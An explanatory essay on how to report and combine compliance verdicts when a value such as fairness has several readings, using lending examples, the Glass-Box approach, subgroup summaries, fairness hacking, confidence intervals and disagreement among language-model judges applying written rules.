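# Reporting and aggregating compliance verdicts across several readings of one value

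## One value, several readings, and a verdict for each

Organisations that build, buy or regulate machine-learning systems often declare that a system meets a value, such as fairness, privacy or transparency. A value is too abstract to test directly, so testers first choose a reading of it, an interpretation precise enough to check a system against. Most values allow several readings, and a system can comply under some and fail under others. Whoever publishes the result has to decide whether to report each verdict or combine them into one, and by what rule. Fairness shows the problem most clearly, because researchers have defined its readings mathematically and measured real systems against them. Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) put the number of such definitions at 21 or more in *AI Fairness*, a practitioners' guide from IBM.

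### One lender, four readings of fairness

Take a lender whose model approves or rejects applications for personal loans. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, with 100 people in each. Suppose the lender has a test file that shows for every applicant whether he or she would repay, with these invented counts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 30 |
| Would repay, rejected | 12 | 10 |
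| Would not repay, approved | 12 | 9 |
| Would not repay, rejected | 28 | 51 |

Demographic parity requires groups to receive the favourable outcome at equal rates. The model approves 60 people in group A (48 + 12) and 39 in group B (30 + 9), so the rates are 60% and 39%. Demographic parity does not depend on whether the applicants would repay.

Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would repay, the model approve the same share of each group. That share, the true positive rate, is 80% in group A (48 out of 60) and 75% in group B (30 out of 40). Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would not repay. The share of them the model approves, the false positive rate, is 30% in group A (12 out of 40) and 15% in group B (9 out of 60).

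Predictive parity requires that, among the people the model approved, the same share repay in each group. In group A, 48 out of 60 repay, or 80%, and in group B, 30 out of 39 repay, or about 77%.

Let G be the group, Ŷ = 1 mean approval and Y = 1 mean repayment. Demographic parity requires Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). Equal opportunity requires Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B), and equalised odds requires the same equality for Y = 0 too. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both, using loans as its running example. Predictive parity swaps Y and Ŷ in the equal opportunity condition, so it requires Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

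### From a gap to a verdict and a margin

Real data almost never give exact equality, so a check needs two more parts. A metric is a number that measures how far the system departs from a reading; for the lender, let it be the gap between the two groups' rates. A threshold is the largest departure that still counts as compliance; let it be 0.10, or ten percentage points, for every reading. The verdict is a pass if the gap is no larger than the threshold and a fail if it is larger. The margin is the distance between the measured result and the threshold. With d for the departure and t for the threshold, it is

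m = (t − d) / t

A margin of 1 means no departure, 0 means a departure exactly at the threshold, and a negative margin means failure. At −1, the departure is twice the threshold.

| Reading | Group A | Group B | Gap | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60% | 39% | 0.21 | −1.1 | fail |
| Equal opportunity | 80% | 75% | 0.05 | 0.5 | pass |
| Equalised odds | 80% and 30% | 75% and 15% | 0.15 | −0.5 | fail |
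| Predictive parity | 80% | 77% | 0.03 | 0.7 | pass |

The same model, tested on the same 200 people, is fair under two readings and unfair under two, and no measurement error is involved.

The verdict for equalised odds, however, depends on how the testers combine two gaps, 0.05 and 0.15. The table uses the larger, so the system fails. If the testers average them instead, the departure is 0.10, exactly on the threshold, and the system passes. Neither metric is unusual, and AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, includes an averaged one. Because one reading can have several metrics, a bare statement that a system "satisfies equalised odds" leaves out information that can reverse the verdict.

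Thresholds are also a choice. The well-known "80% rule" from the legal literature, which Hardt and colleagues mention, compares approval rates as a ratio instead of a difference. The lender's ratio is 39 to 60, or 65%, so the lender would fail on that metric too.

A third verdict, undetermined, is common in lending. Unlike the invented test file, a real lender's records show repayment only for people who received loans. Those records are enough to assess predictive parity, which concerns only approved applicants. The true and false positive rates also depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the verdicts on equal opportunity and equalised odds remain undetermined unless the lender can estimate those missing outcomes. Demographic parity requires no outcome data, which Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*,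 give as the reason many legal and professional frameworks adopt it.

### What each reading assumes

Of these readings, critics attack demographic parity most directly. Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. They also objected that it can rule out a perfect model. If the invented lender approved exactly the people who would repay, it would approve 60 in group A and 40 in group B, a gap of 0.20. It would fail demographic parity but satisfy equalised odds, which always allows a perfect model.

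The reply is that "who would repay" may not be a neutral fact. Mahoney and colleagues describe two worldviews, using SAT scores in university admissions as their example. In "What You See is What You Get", the scores reflect ability, so a university can use them to compare applicants. In "We're All Equal", all groups are equal in ability and the scores may contain structural bias, so a difference in scores between groups is not evidence of a difference in ability. Mahoney and colleagues recommend equalised odds metrics to people who hold the first view and demographic parity metrics to people who hold the second. The lender cannot tell from its 200 records which view is right.

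Equal opportunity has its own assumptions. For credit, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists three: that a loan benefits everyone equally, that only people who would repay have a claim to be considered, and that equal acceptance rates among those people are the goal even if reaching it leaves both men and women worse off. The second assumption is persuasive for lending because a loan that borrowers cannot repay may harm them.

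A system can also pass several readings and be useless. Bargh and colleagues work through a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer study. One in three of its 6,000 experienced workers repays on time, and one in ten of its 2,000 young workers. The bank preselects 30% of each group, and its true and false positive rates are also 30% in both. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all hold exactly. But a model that picks good and bad risks at the same rate is doing no better than a lottery. Predictive parity fails on the same counts: of the preselected applicants, 600 out of 1,800 experienced workers would repay and only 60 out of 600 young ones. (When repayment rates differ between groups, some readings conflict as a matter of proof, which is a serious matter for any rule that demands a pass on all of them.)

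The best-known split verdict concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) reports that journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool classified Black defendants as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, and that the developer answered that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true, because ProPublica was applying part of equalised odds and the developer was applying predictive parity.

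Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found another kind of split at an American online lender. The lender's model follows fair-lending law by not using race or gender, so it passes under the reading "decide without regard to race or gender". The auditors then tested a second reading, that equally creditworthy people should get similar prices. They reasoned that if prices follow risk accurately, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. Across 79,251 loans from 2019, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women returned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. The lender withheld its own risk score, so the auditors rebuilt a model from the same inputs. The rebuilt model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. A version that used race and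 gender corrected these errors, but it would be illegal and would cut approvals of Black borrowers by three percentage points. Race and gender were inferred largely from names, so the exact sizes of these gaps deserve some caution, but the conflict between the two readings does not depend on them.

The list of readings can also grow. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) trained lending models to meet demographic parity, equalised odds or predictive parity, then compared how much effort rejected women and men would need to overturn the decision. The effort remained unequal under all three criteria.

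European law does not remove the choice. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. The criterion has to come from providers, standards bodies and the interpretation of anti-discrimination law.

### The Glass-Box approach

If several readings are legitimate, a tester can at least state each one openly and check the system against it. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) proposed a general procedure for doing so. It applies to any value, and because it concerns only inputs and outputs, it also applies to systems whose inner workings the tester cannot see. Norms on those inputs and outputs form a box around the system, and a system that stays inside the box adheres to the value in a specific context.

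The procedure begins with an interpretation stage, in which designers and stakeholders translate the value into norms and the norms into checkable requirements. The links between levels have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the researchers' example, from a mortgage customer's point of view, revealing only the personal information that the tax agency has counts as respecting privacy. That norm becomes the requirement that no other personal data may enter the system. Because the context is part of the statement, a hospital or a bank in another country could reject the link without contradiction. A second relation, "for the sake of", links each requirement back to the norm and value behind it, so that anyone can trace why a check exists.

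The observation stage then tests the system against the requirements, by formal verification, by simulation or by monitoring it in use. Some sensible norms have to be dropped at this stage, because a machine must be able to check them quickly and with few resources. The researchers mention a bank that trains a neural network on its past decisions so that it will treat similar cases alike. The bank can easily build such a system, but it will struggle to verify that no decision differs from similar ones by more than a certain percentage.

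### The mortgage case

The researchers' main example is a system that decides on mortgages. They first ask whom the decision should be fair to, and find at least three answers.

Fairness between bank and customer means that the bank should not run a high risk of losing its money and that the customer should get a mortgage if she can afford it. Each requirement suggests a norm. The bank should grant a mortgage that is below 70% of the property's execution value, because it could then recover its money by selling the property. It should also grant a mortgage whose monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income.

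Fairness between customers means people in comparable situations get the same decision. One norm for this might be that customers in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes no more than $100 apart, get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Fairness over time means the bank does not change its policy drastically from one day to the next without warning.

Each norm is checkable, but with different evidence. An examiner can test the 30% norm on a single application, but needs data on many applicants within a given period and region to test the norm about comparable customers.

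The norms can also give different verdicts on the same decisions. Aler Tubella and colleagues remark that a bank using the 30% norm will be fair between customers and over time. Everyone does face the same rule, but the bank can still violate their own norm for comparable customers. Suppose two applicants in the same age bracket want the same loan, with payments of $1,190 a month, on properties where the 70% norm does not apply. One earns $4,000 a month, 30% of which is $1,200, and the other earns $3,950, 30% of which is $1,185. The 30% norm obliges the bank to accept the first applicant and leaves it free to refuse the second. If it refuses, it complies with the reading of fairness between bank and customer but violates the reading of fairness between customers, and any fixed cut-off will produce pairs like this.

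Each norm involves further choices. The researchers say bias enters through the definition of "comparable". If the bank looks at expected income over ten years rather than only the next year, it favours people with permanent jobs. Their attempts to write a norm for interest rates show how easily a threshold can fail. A cap of one and a half times the central bank's rate may work in ordinary years but becomes very hard to maintain when that rate falls to zero. A cap two percentage points above the central bank's rate may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

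*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows how a threshold can be chosen. It discusses Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline, partly because its price ranges were "comparable to previous years' prices". To make that phrase checkable, the researchers proposed that the price range of a fare tier should not differ by more than 30% from the average for the same tier, route and day over the previous five years. Neither number follows from the word "comparable", so the researchers want the people affected by the norm, and regulators where possible, to discuss it before anyone relies on it.

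### From several verdicts to one

The Glass-Box procedure lets an examiner say in which contexts a system adheres to a value and compare its compliance under different interpretations. Within one context, "and" and "or" join the norms that make up an interpretation. But the 2019 paper gives no rule for combining verdicts from different interpretations, so the mortgage system that is fair between bank and customer and unfair between customers has two results.

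*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum, 2022) builds on the Glass-Box approach and lets users load several policies at once. Where two policies define a value differently, the framework keeps the definitions as separate components. Its rule is to give each category the worst score within it. This is meant to counteract "ethics washing", in which an organisation does well on something minor to make up for a major failure elsewhere.

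Other rules are available, and four cover most of the ground:

- Under the conjunctive rule, the system passes only if it passes every reading, so the invented lender fails.
- Under the worst-case rule, the system receives the smallest margin it has on any reading, which for the lender is −1.1, from demographic parity.
- Under the majority rule, the system passes if it passes more than half of the readings, and the lender's two out of four are not enough.
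- Under the weighted rule, weights combine the results into one score for comparison with a threshold, and equal weights on the lender's four margins give about −0.10, just below a threshold of zero.

All four rules count against the lender, but some less firmly than others. If the testers measure equalised odds by the average gap instead of the larger one, the margin on that reading rises from −0.5 to 0, and the lender passes three of the four readings. It then passes under the majority rule, and also under the weighted rule, where its score rises to about 0.02. It still fails under the conjunctive and worst-case rules because the 21-point gap in approval rates remains.

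Under two of these rules, a defensible change of metric would let the lender publish a certificate, a single public statement that its system passes. The lender could instead publish a compliance profile, which reports the verdict and margin of every reading separately. When the verdicts differ, should people receive a profile or a single result, and if a single result, which rule should determine it?

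## Preparing the verdicts before combining them

Every rule for combining verdicts takes the list of readings and their results as given. A good deal can go wrong before that point. Whoever draws up the list can leave out an awkward reading, enter one reading twice, move a threshold after seeing the result, or record a firm pass on data too thin to support one. A careful tester works in this order:

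1. Decide which readings are admissible, and record who decided.
2. Group the metrics that measure the same reading, so that each reading gets one verdict.
3. Fix the metric, the groups and the threshold for each reading.
4. Measure the system and estimate how uncertain each result is.
5. Record a pass, a fail or "undetermined" for each reading.

The first three steps belong before anyone sees a result.

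### Which readings are admissible

A reading is admissible if those responsible have accepted it as a legitimate interpretation of the value in this context. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) offers three tests that can be used here, although they were written for interpreting rules in prose. An interpretation should rely on the rule's text (relevance), have legal or practical support (groundedness), and have reasoning without contradictions (consistency).

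These tests remove bad readings but don't choose among good ones. For a lender, demographic parity and predictive parity both pass, because each has a defensible rationale and is internally consistent. The two can contradict each other, but this is not a reason to reject either.

Who decides which readings to admit matters more than the tests. A lender that draws up its own list has an incentive to admit the readings it passes. In *Same Model, Different People*, a study of whether fairness audits are repeatable, Zhang and Chu (2026) want the auditor, not the audited organisation, to declare the groups and tests before scoring. They add that when the audited organisation alone declares a set of hardware and software settings, that set certifies only the organisation's own choice. The same holds for a set of readings. But an auditor has no special authority on what fairness means, and Meding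 and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, raise the possibility of giving priority to the people the decisions affect.

Meding and Hagendorff also advise reporting only the metrics that have a justification, rather than every available one, because some will contradict others. Testers who do report them all should explain why they dismissed some of the results. A list of rejected readings, with a reason for each, meets both concerns.

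### Metrics that measure the same reading

Some metrics always show the same gap between groups. In each group, the false positive rate and the true negative rate add up to 1, so the gap is the same size for both. The invented lender's false positive rates of 30% and 15% leave true negative rates (the shares it correctly rejects) of 70% and 85%, and the gap is 0.15 either way. Meding and Hagendorff's set of metrics includes both false positives and true negatives. A tester who enters both as separate readings records one failure twice, which would distort a majority vote.

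Other metrics overlap only in part. Equal opportunity is one of the two conditions in equalised odds. If both metrics use the same threshold, and equalised odds is measured by the larger of its two gaps, a system that fails equal opportunity always fails equalised odds. They remain separate readings, because a lender can defend equal opportunity and reject equalised odds, but their verdicts are not independent evidence.

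It is better to group readings by meaning than by how closely their results correlate. Meding and Hagendorff cite work by Friedler and colleagues in which different fairness measures correlated strongly with one another. But two readings that correlate across many models may still give different verdicts on the one model under test.

Two metrics in one group can give different verdicts, as the average gap and the larger gap did for the lender's equalised odds. The testers can name one metric as primary in advance and keep the other as a check. If they cannot agree on which should be primary, they probably hold two different readings. The average lets a small gap in one error rate make up for a large gap in the other, and some people would reject that on principle.

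### Differences and ratios

Suppose a screening tool shortlists 3% of the men who apply for a job and 2% of the women. The gap of 0.01 is well within a threshold of 0.10, with a margin of 0.9, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.67, which fails the 80% rule. The verdicts can swap at high rates. If the tool shortlists 95% of men and 80% of women, the gap of 0.15 fails and the ratio of 0.84 passes.

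Call the higher rate p and the lower rate q. The 80% rule requires q / p ≥ 0.8, which is the same as

p − q ≤ 0.2p

So the rule also limits the gap, but that limit shrinks as the rates fall. The limit is 0.10 when p is 50%. The ratio is the stricter test when p is below 50%, and the difference is stricter when p is above it.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. The tool that shortlists 3% and 2% rejects 97% and 98%, a ratio of 0.99. The difference is one percentage point whether the tester counts shortlistings or rejections.

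The choice between differences and ratios can decide the verdict when selection rates are low, although *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes its consequences as modest when there are only two groups. One language model that Zhang and Chu tested as a classifier of employment status selected only 0.094% of 75,763 people. If about half of those people were men, the gap between men's and women's selection rates could not exceed 0.2 percentage points, even if everyone selected were a man. The model could therefore hardly fail a difference test with a threshold of 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

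A difference shows how many people in every hundred are affected, and a ratio shows how much worse one group's chances are. For scarce benefits, such as places on a shortlist, people are usually arguing about the ratio.

### From many subgroups to one number

So far there have been two groups and one gap. Testers who look at combinations of attributes, such as sex and race together, get many more of both. With n subgroups there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten subgroups produce 45 gaps. Testers have to reduce these to one number before the reading can have a verdict, so a good deal of aggregation happens before anyone combines readings.

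Take three invented systems, each with four subgroups of equal size:

| Pattern | Approval rates | Largest gap | Average gap | Gaps above 0.10 | Largest distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subgroup isolated | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3 of 6 | 0.60 |
| Two blocks | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 4 of 6 | 0.40 |
| Steady spread | 90%, 60%, 40%, 10% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 6 of 6 | 0.40 |

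All three systems are equally unfair by the largest gap. The system that isolates one subgroup is the fairest by the average gap but the least fair by distance from the mean. The system with the steady spread ranks last by the number of gaps above 0.10.

Monnier and colleagues used patterns like these to show that the choice of summary matters, then tested whether it matters for trained models. They classify summaries by three choices the tester makes: whether to compare each subgroup with every other subgroup or with the mean, how to combine the resulting gaps (for instance, by taking the maximum, a sum or the share above a limit), and whether to weight them. The weights can favor large subgroups, to reduce noise, or small ones, to protect people whom an average would hide.

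The test on trained models used seven standard classifiers fitted to UCI Adult, a widely used set of American census records, and measured the true positive rate in ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Each classifier ranked fairest under at least one summary of the gaps in that rate. A support vector classifier ranked fairest by the largest gap but most biased by the share of gaps above 0.2 or 0.3. A decision tree did poorly on summaries that add up the gaps or take the largest, but ranked fairest by the share above 0.2.

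They also drew 1,000 random sets of subgroup rates and compared how different summaries ordered them, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.87 with four subgroups, and between 0.49 and 0.79 with eight. At 0.49, two summaries order roughly a quarter of all pairs of sets differently. Random rates may not resemble those of real systems, so these figures are little evidence of how often auditors will meet a reversal, but reversals did occur with ordinary classifiers on census data.

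Most earlier work on combined subgroups uses the largest gap, often without discussing why. This makes sense when the main worry is one badly treated subgroup, but noise affects the largest gap more than any other summary, since the largest of 45 uncertain gaps will tend to be an overestimate. Monnier and colleagues recommend starting from the pattern of gaps that would be worst in the given setting. For a criminal-justice tool, where a subgroup might face a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, they suggest the share of gaps above a high limit. For broad income inequality, they suggest the sum of all gaps.

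The definition of the groups can matter as much as the summary. One of Zhang and Chu's language models, tested on mortgage records, failed equalised odds by sex at a threshold of 0.05 in its most precise run. The largest gap was between women's applications and "joint" ones, where applicant and co-applicant differ in sex. The model passed when only men's and women's applications were compared.

### Fixing the choices before the results are known

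A tester who can see the results while making these choices can usually find a combination that passes. Meding and Hagendorff call this fairness hacking, after p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A tester can use fairness hacking to hide discrimination or to find it, either by keeping the metric fixed and searching through attributes such as sex, age or marital status, or by keeping the attribute fixed and searching through metrics.

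They demonstrated both on an American health survey, with a model that predicts how much medical care people use. For race, eight of 12 metrics indicated a bias against Black people and four indicated a bias against white people. For widowhood, the split was ten to two. Someone who could choose a single metric to report could therefore have claimed a bias in either direction.

The survey has 134 two-valued attributes, and a search through all of them will find some gaps that arise by chance. The usual remedy is to widen the confidence intervals according to the number of tests. Before that correction, the racial gaps in equal opportunity, error rate and demographic parity were all statistically significant. Afterwards, only the gap in demographic parity was significant, at 8.4 percentage points with an interval from 2.2 to 14.6. The gap in equal opportunity was still 12.1 points, but its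 interval now included zero. A company that wants a clean result could therefore abuse the correction by testing many irrelevant attributes and correcting for all of them. To prevent this, the list of attributes, like the metric, needs to be fixed in advance.

Researchers can hack a result without changing the metric or the attribute. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every combination of defensible choices and look at the spread of results. They trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts who has public health insurance, and evaluated each version in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared racial groups separately or merged all minorities into one, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they used, such as Los Angeles only or citizens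 only. The metric was always the equalised odds difference, which runs from 0 (equal error rates) to 1.

Changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9 for 94.51% of the models, and across the entire range for 5.80%. A model that scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation could reach a perfect 0 under another.

Those figures probably overstate the freedom of an honest tester. Some of the 28 evaluations leave out subgroups, which Simson and colleagues strongly discourage. The smallest racial group also makes up only about 0.01% of the data, so an error rate calculated from its few members can easily be 0 or 1. A dishonest tester, however, would use such options.

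Testers have two defences, which work well together. They can pre-register the test by publishing their readings, metrics, groups and thresholds before they run it. They can also run a multiverse analysis and publish the spread of results. *Making Uncertainty Visible*, a 2026 paper on computational social science, recommends planning and pre-registering such analyses, or at least running them afterwards.

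 A tester can then name one evaluation as the official one and use the others to show how far the verdict depends on it.

Zhang and Chu's study is a fair model of the practice. They committed their plan to version control before any run and labelled every analysis as planned in advance, planned later or exploratory. They admit that the dates are their own record and not an external registration. Pre-registration is also weaker in commercial settings, because a developer who has tested a system for months already knows which thresholds it will meet. This is another reason to let an outsider set the thresholds. If a new reading turns up after the test, the testers can add it and label it as a later addition, but they should not remove any existing reading.

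### When the data cannot settle a verdict

The lender's verdicts treated the 200 people in the test file as everyone who mattered. If they are instead a sample of future applicants, each gap has a margin of error. For rates p and sample sizes n in groups A and B, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

The verdict is a pass if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10, a fail if it lies entirely below −0.10 or entirely above 0.10, and "undetermined" otherwise.

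| Reading | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.35 | undetermined |
| Equal opportunity | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.22 | undetermined |
| Equalised odds (false positive rates) | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.32 | undetermined |
| Predictive parity | 0.03 | −0.14 to 0.20 | undetermined |

The sample is too small to confirm any of the four verdicts. If the rates stayed the same, about 300 applicants would be enough to confirm the failure on demographic parity, but confirming the pass on equal opportunity would take about 2,300. The metric also matters for the shortlisting tool. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the one-point gap is a secure pass, but the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.38 to 1.17, so the verdict under the 80% rule is undetermined.

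*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a "no-power zone" in which a subgroup is too small for a test to detect unfairness. A result of "no significant difference" in that zone is not a pass, because the test could not have found a difference of the size that matters.

Zhang and Chu offer some evidence that the third verdict, "undetermined", is useful in practice. They kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic or which reduced-precision format the model ran in. Reduced precision changed six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the threshold, and none of the other 43. In a second, larger language model, it changed two of the five verdicts whose interval contained the threshold and none of the other 15. In one of those cases, a faster 8-bit format reduced the gap in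 selection rates between men and women from 0.0567 to 0.0417, against a threshold of 0.05, and turned a fail into a pass. The original interval ran from 0.043 to 0.070, so the verdict should have been "undetermined". The pattern does not always hold. At another, exploratory threshold, the 8-bit format reversed a verdict whose interval had excluded that threshold.

### Rules written in prose

Many values are never written as formulas. AI companies publish long rule documents for their models, and testers often use another language model to judge whether a response complies. The verdict then depends on the judge model's reading of the rules, which usually goes unstated.

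He et al. gave five judge models real conversations and 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in over 85% of conversations, and one of those was the rule on "universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". This is a low threshold for disagreement, since one dissent among five judges is enough. Telling the judges how to interpret the text, for example narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though not every instruction helped with every rule.

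In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three judges apply OpenAI's published rules. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and the paper traced much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the rules. In the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, a majority of judges faulted all five models 9.7% of the time. When any one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%. The scenarios were designed to set values against each other, so ordinary conversations would probably produce less disagreement.

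The choice of judge can also change whether a system meets a threshold. In *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well models follow written policies, GPT-4o broke the hard constraints in its own specification in 35.0%, 22.5% or 42.5% of 40 test cases, depending on which of three judges assessed it. With a limit of 30%, it would pass under one judge and fail under the other two. The judges largely agreed on the models' ranking, so reporting that would have been safer than reporting a pass or fail.

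A single judge can read a rule differently depending on whether it sees the rule alone or with others. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six judges about each rule separately and then about the whole set. In one case, where a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old, the judge found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all the rules together. The two procedures conflicted in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with 57 rules. The judges were nearly always more lenient with the full set. The lenient verdict is not necessarily wrong, since lawyers also read provisions in light of the surrounding ones, but testers need to choose a procedure in advance and record each rule's verdict. Liao and colleagues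 also let judges answer "unsure". If no rule is violated but the verdict on at least one is "unsure", the combined verdict is "unsure".

A prior question is whether a rule can be checked mechanically. Code can check whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was adequate. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) asked four models to sort 832 conditions, from sources including the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgement. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and at least one model dissented on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act.

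More detailed instructions produced more agreement but not much more accuracy. The models newly agreed on 71 regulatory conditions and were right on 57.7% of them, while always answering "a fixed check will do" would have scored 74.6%. Another language model supplied most of the answers used for scoring, which weakens that comparison. The models' disagreement does not depend on those answers, and it persisted on 53 rules that a person had sorted.

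One of the two possible mistakes is more serious than the other. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Using a judge to compare two dates wastes a little money. Using a fixed check to decide what is "material" passes every disclosure that mentions a conflict, even though nobody has assessed whether that conflict was the right one to disclose. Until a person or a named judge has decided that part, its verdict should be recorded as "undetermined".

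## Requiring every reading to pass: the conjunctive and worst-case rules

With n admissible readings, and mᵢ as a system's margin on reading i, the conjunctive rule requires

m₁ ≥ 0 and m₂ ≥ 0 and … and mₙ ≥ 0

The worst-case rule gives the system a score, the smallest of its margins:

M = min(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ)

The system passes if M ≥ 0. As long as each margin is defined to be zero at its own threshold, the two rules agree on pass or fail, because the smallest of several numbers is at least zero exactly when all of them are.

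The worst-case rule also shows how badly the system fails and on which reading, as with the invented lender's −1.1 on demographic parity. Neither rule shows how many readings the system fails. A lender with a margin of −1.1 on all four readings would get the same score as the invented one, which passes two. Testers can break such ties by comparing the second-smallest margins, then the third-smallest, and so on, a method economists call leximin.

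One certain fail makes the overall result a fail, even if other verdicts are undetermined. If no verdict is a fail, one undetermined verdict leaves the overall result undetermined. A real lender that knows nothing about whether rejected applicants would have repaid can therefore fail on demographic parity alone, but it cannot pass.

### Scaling and ranking

Suppose reading 1 has a threshold of 0.10 and reading 2 a stricter one of 0.02, and two systems have these gaps:

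| | Gap on reading 1 | Gap on reading 2 | Smallest t − d | Smallest (t − d) / t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.6 |
| System Y | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −1.5 |

Both systems fail, however the testers scale the margins. But Y is better if they measure the distance to the threshold in percentage points, and X is better if they divide that distance by the threshold. Rescaling the margins doesn't change whether a system passes, as long as zero stays at the threshold, but it can change the ranking unless the testers rescale every reading in the same way.

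Dividing by the threshold gives strict readings more influence. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the lowest possible margin is −9 for a threshold of 0.10 and −49 for a threshold of 0.02. Dividing also assumes that a gap of twice the threshold is equally bad under every reading, which people may reasonably dispute. These issues matter to a buyer who ranks competing systems by their worst margin, but not to a regulator who only needs a pass or fail.

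### What a pass guarantees

The best argument for these rules is that a pass holds whichever admissible reading is right. A bank's regulator, customers and lawyers may never agree on what fairness requires. If the system passes every reading that any of them holds, they don't need to agree, and nobody has to say how probable or important each reading is. Under these rules, a good result on an easy reading also cannot compensate for a bad one on a hard reading.

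A fail is much less informative than a pass. The invented lender fails, yet two defensible readings count it as fair. It is accurate to say that the system did not pass every reading, but calling it unfair goes further than the evidence.

The guarantee also covers only the readings on the list. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness in general. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups; for demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a rejected one. The proof treats the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds when its direction is at right angles to the arrow. A finite list covers only finitely many dimensions, so a nonzero arrow can be at right angles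 to every criterion on the list. The system then fails another criterion, the one that points along the arrow.

This is less damaging than it sounds. The extra criterion is a mathematical construction, and it may detect a difference that nobody regards as unfair, such as one group being older on average. Under the theorem, d criteria are also enough if the only criteria that matter are combinations of d features. A few well-chosen criteria can account for much of the difference. In the COMPAS data, Smola and Smola found that the difference remaining after the best two was too small to measure, although these were the two directions in which the data vary most, not readings that a court would recognise. A certificate should therefore name the readings the system passed, because testers can support the claim "passes these four readings" but not an unqualified claim that the system is fair.

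### The parallel with vague words

Supervaluationism, a view in the philosophy of language, applies a similar rule to vague words. Someone with a little hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and there are many admissible ways to draw the line. Fine (1975) argued in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Admissible ways exclude perverse choices, such as counting the actor Yul Brynner, who had no hair, as not bald.

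If the readings of fairness are the ways of making "this system is fair" precise, then the sentence is true when the system passes every reading and false when it fails every reading. The invented lender passes two and fails two, so on this view it is neither fair nor unfair. A plain conjunctive rule groups this lender with one that fails every reading. Testers can avoid this by reporting three results: passes all, fails all, and mixed.

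A mixed result differs from an undetermined one because more data cannot resolve it. Fine observes that a decision about language can close this kind of gap by extending a word's meaning. For fairness, that would mean deciding that some of the readings do not apply to lending.

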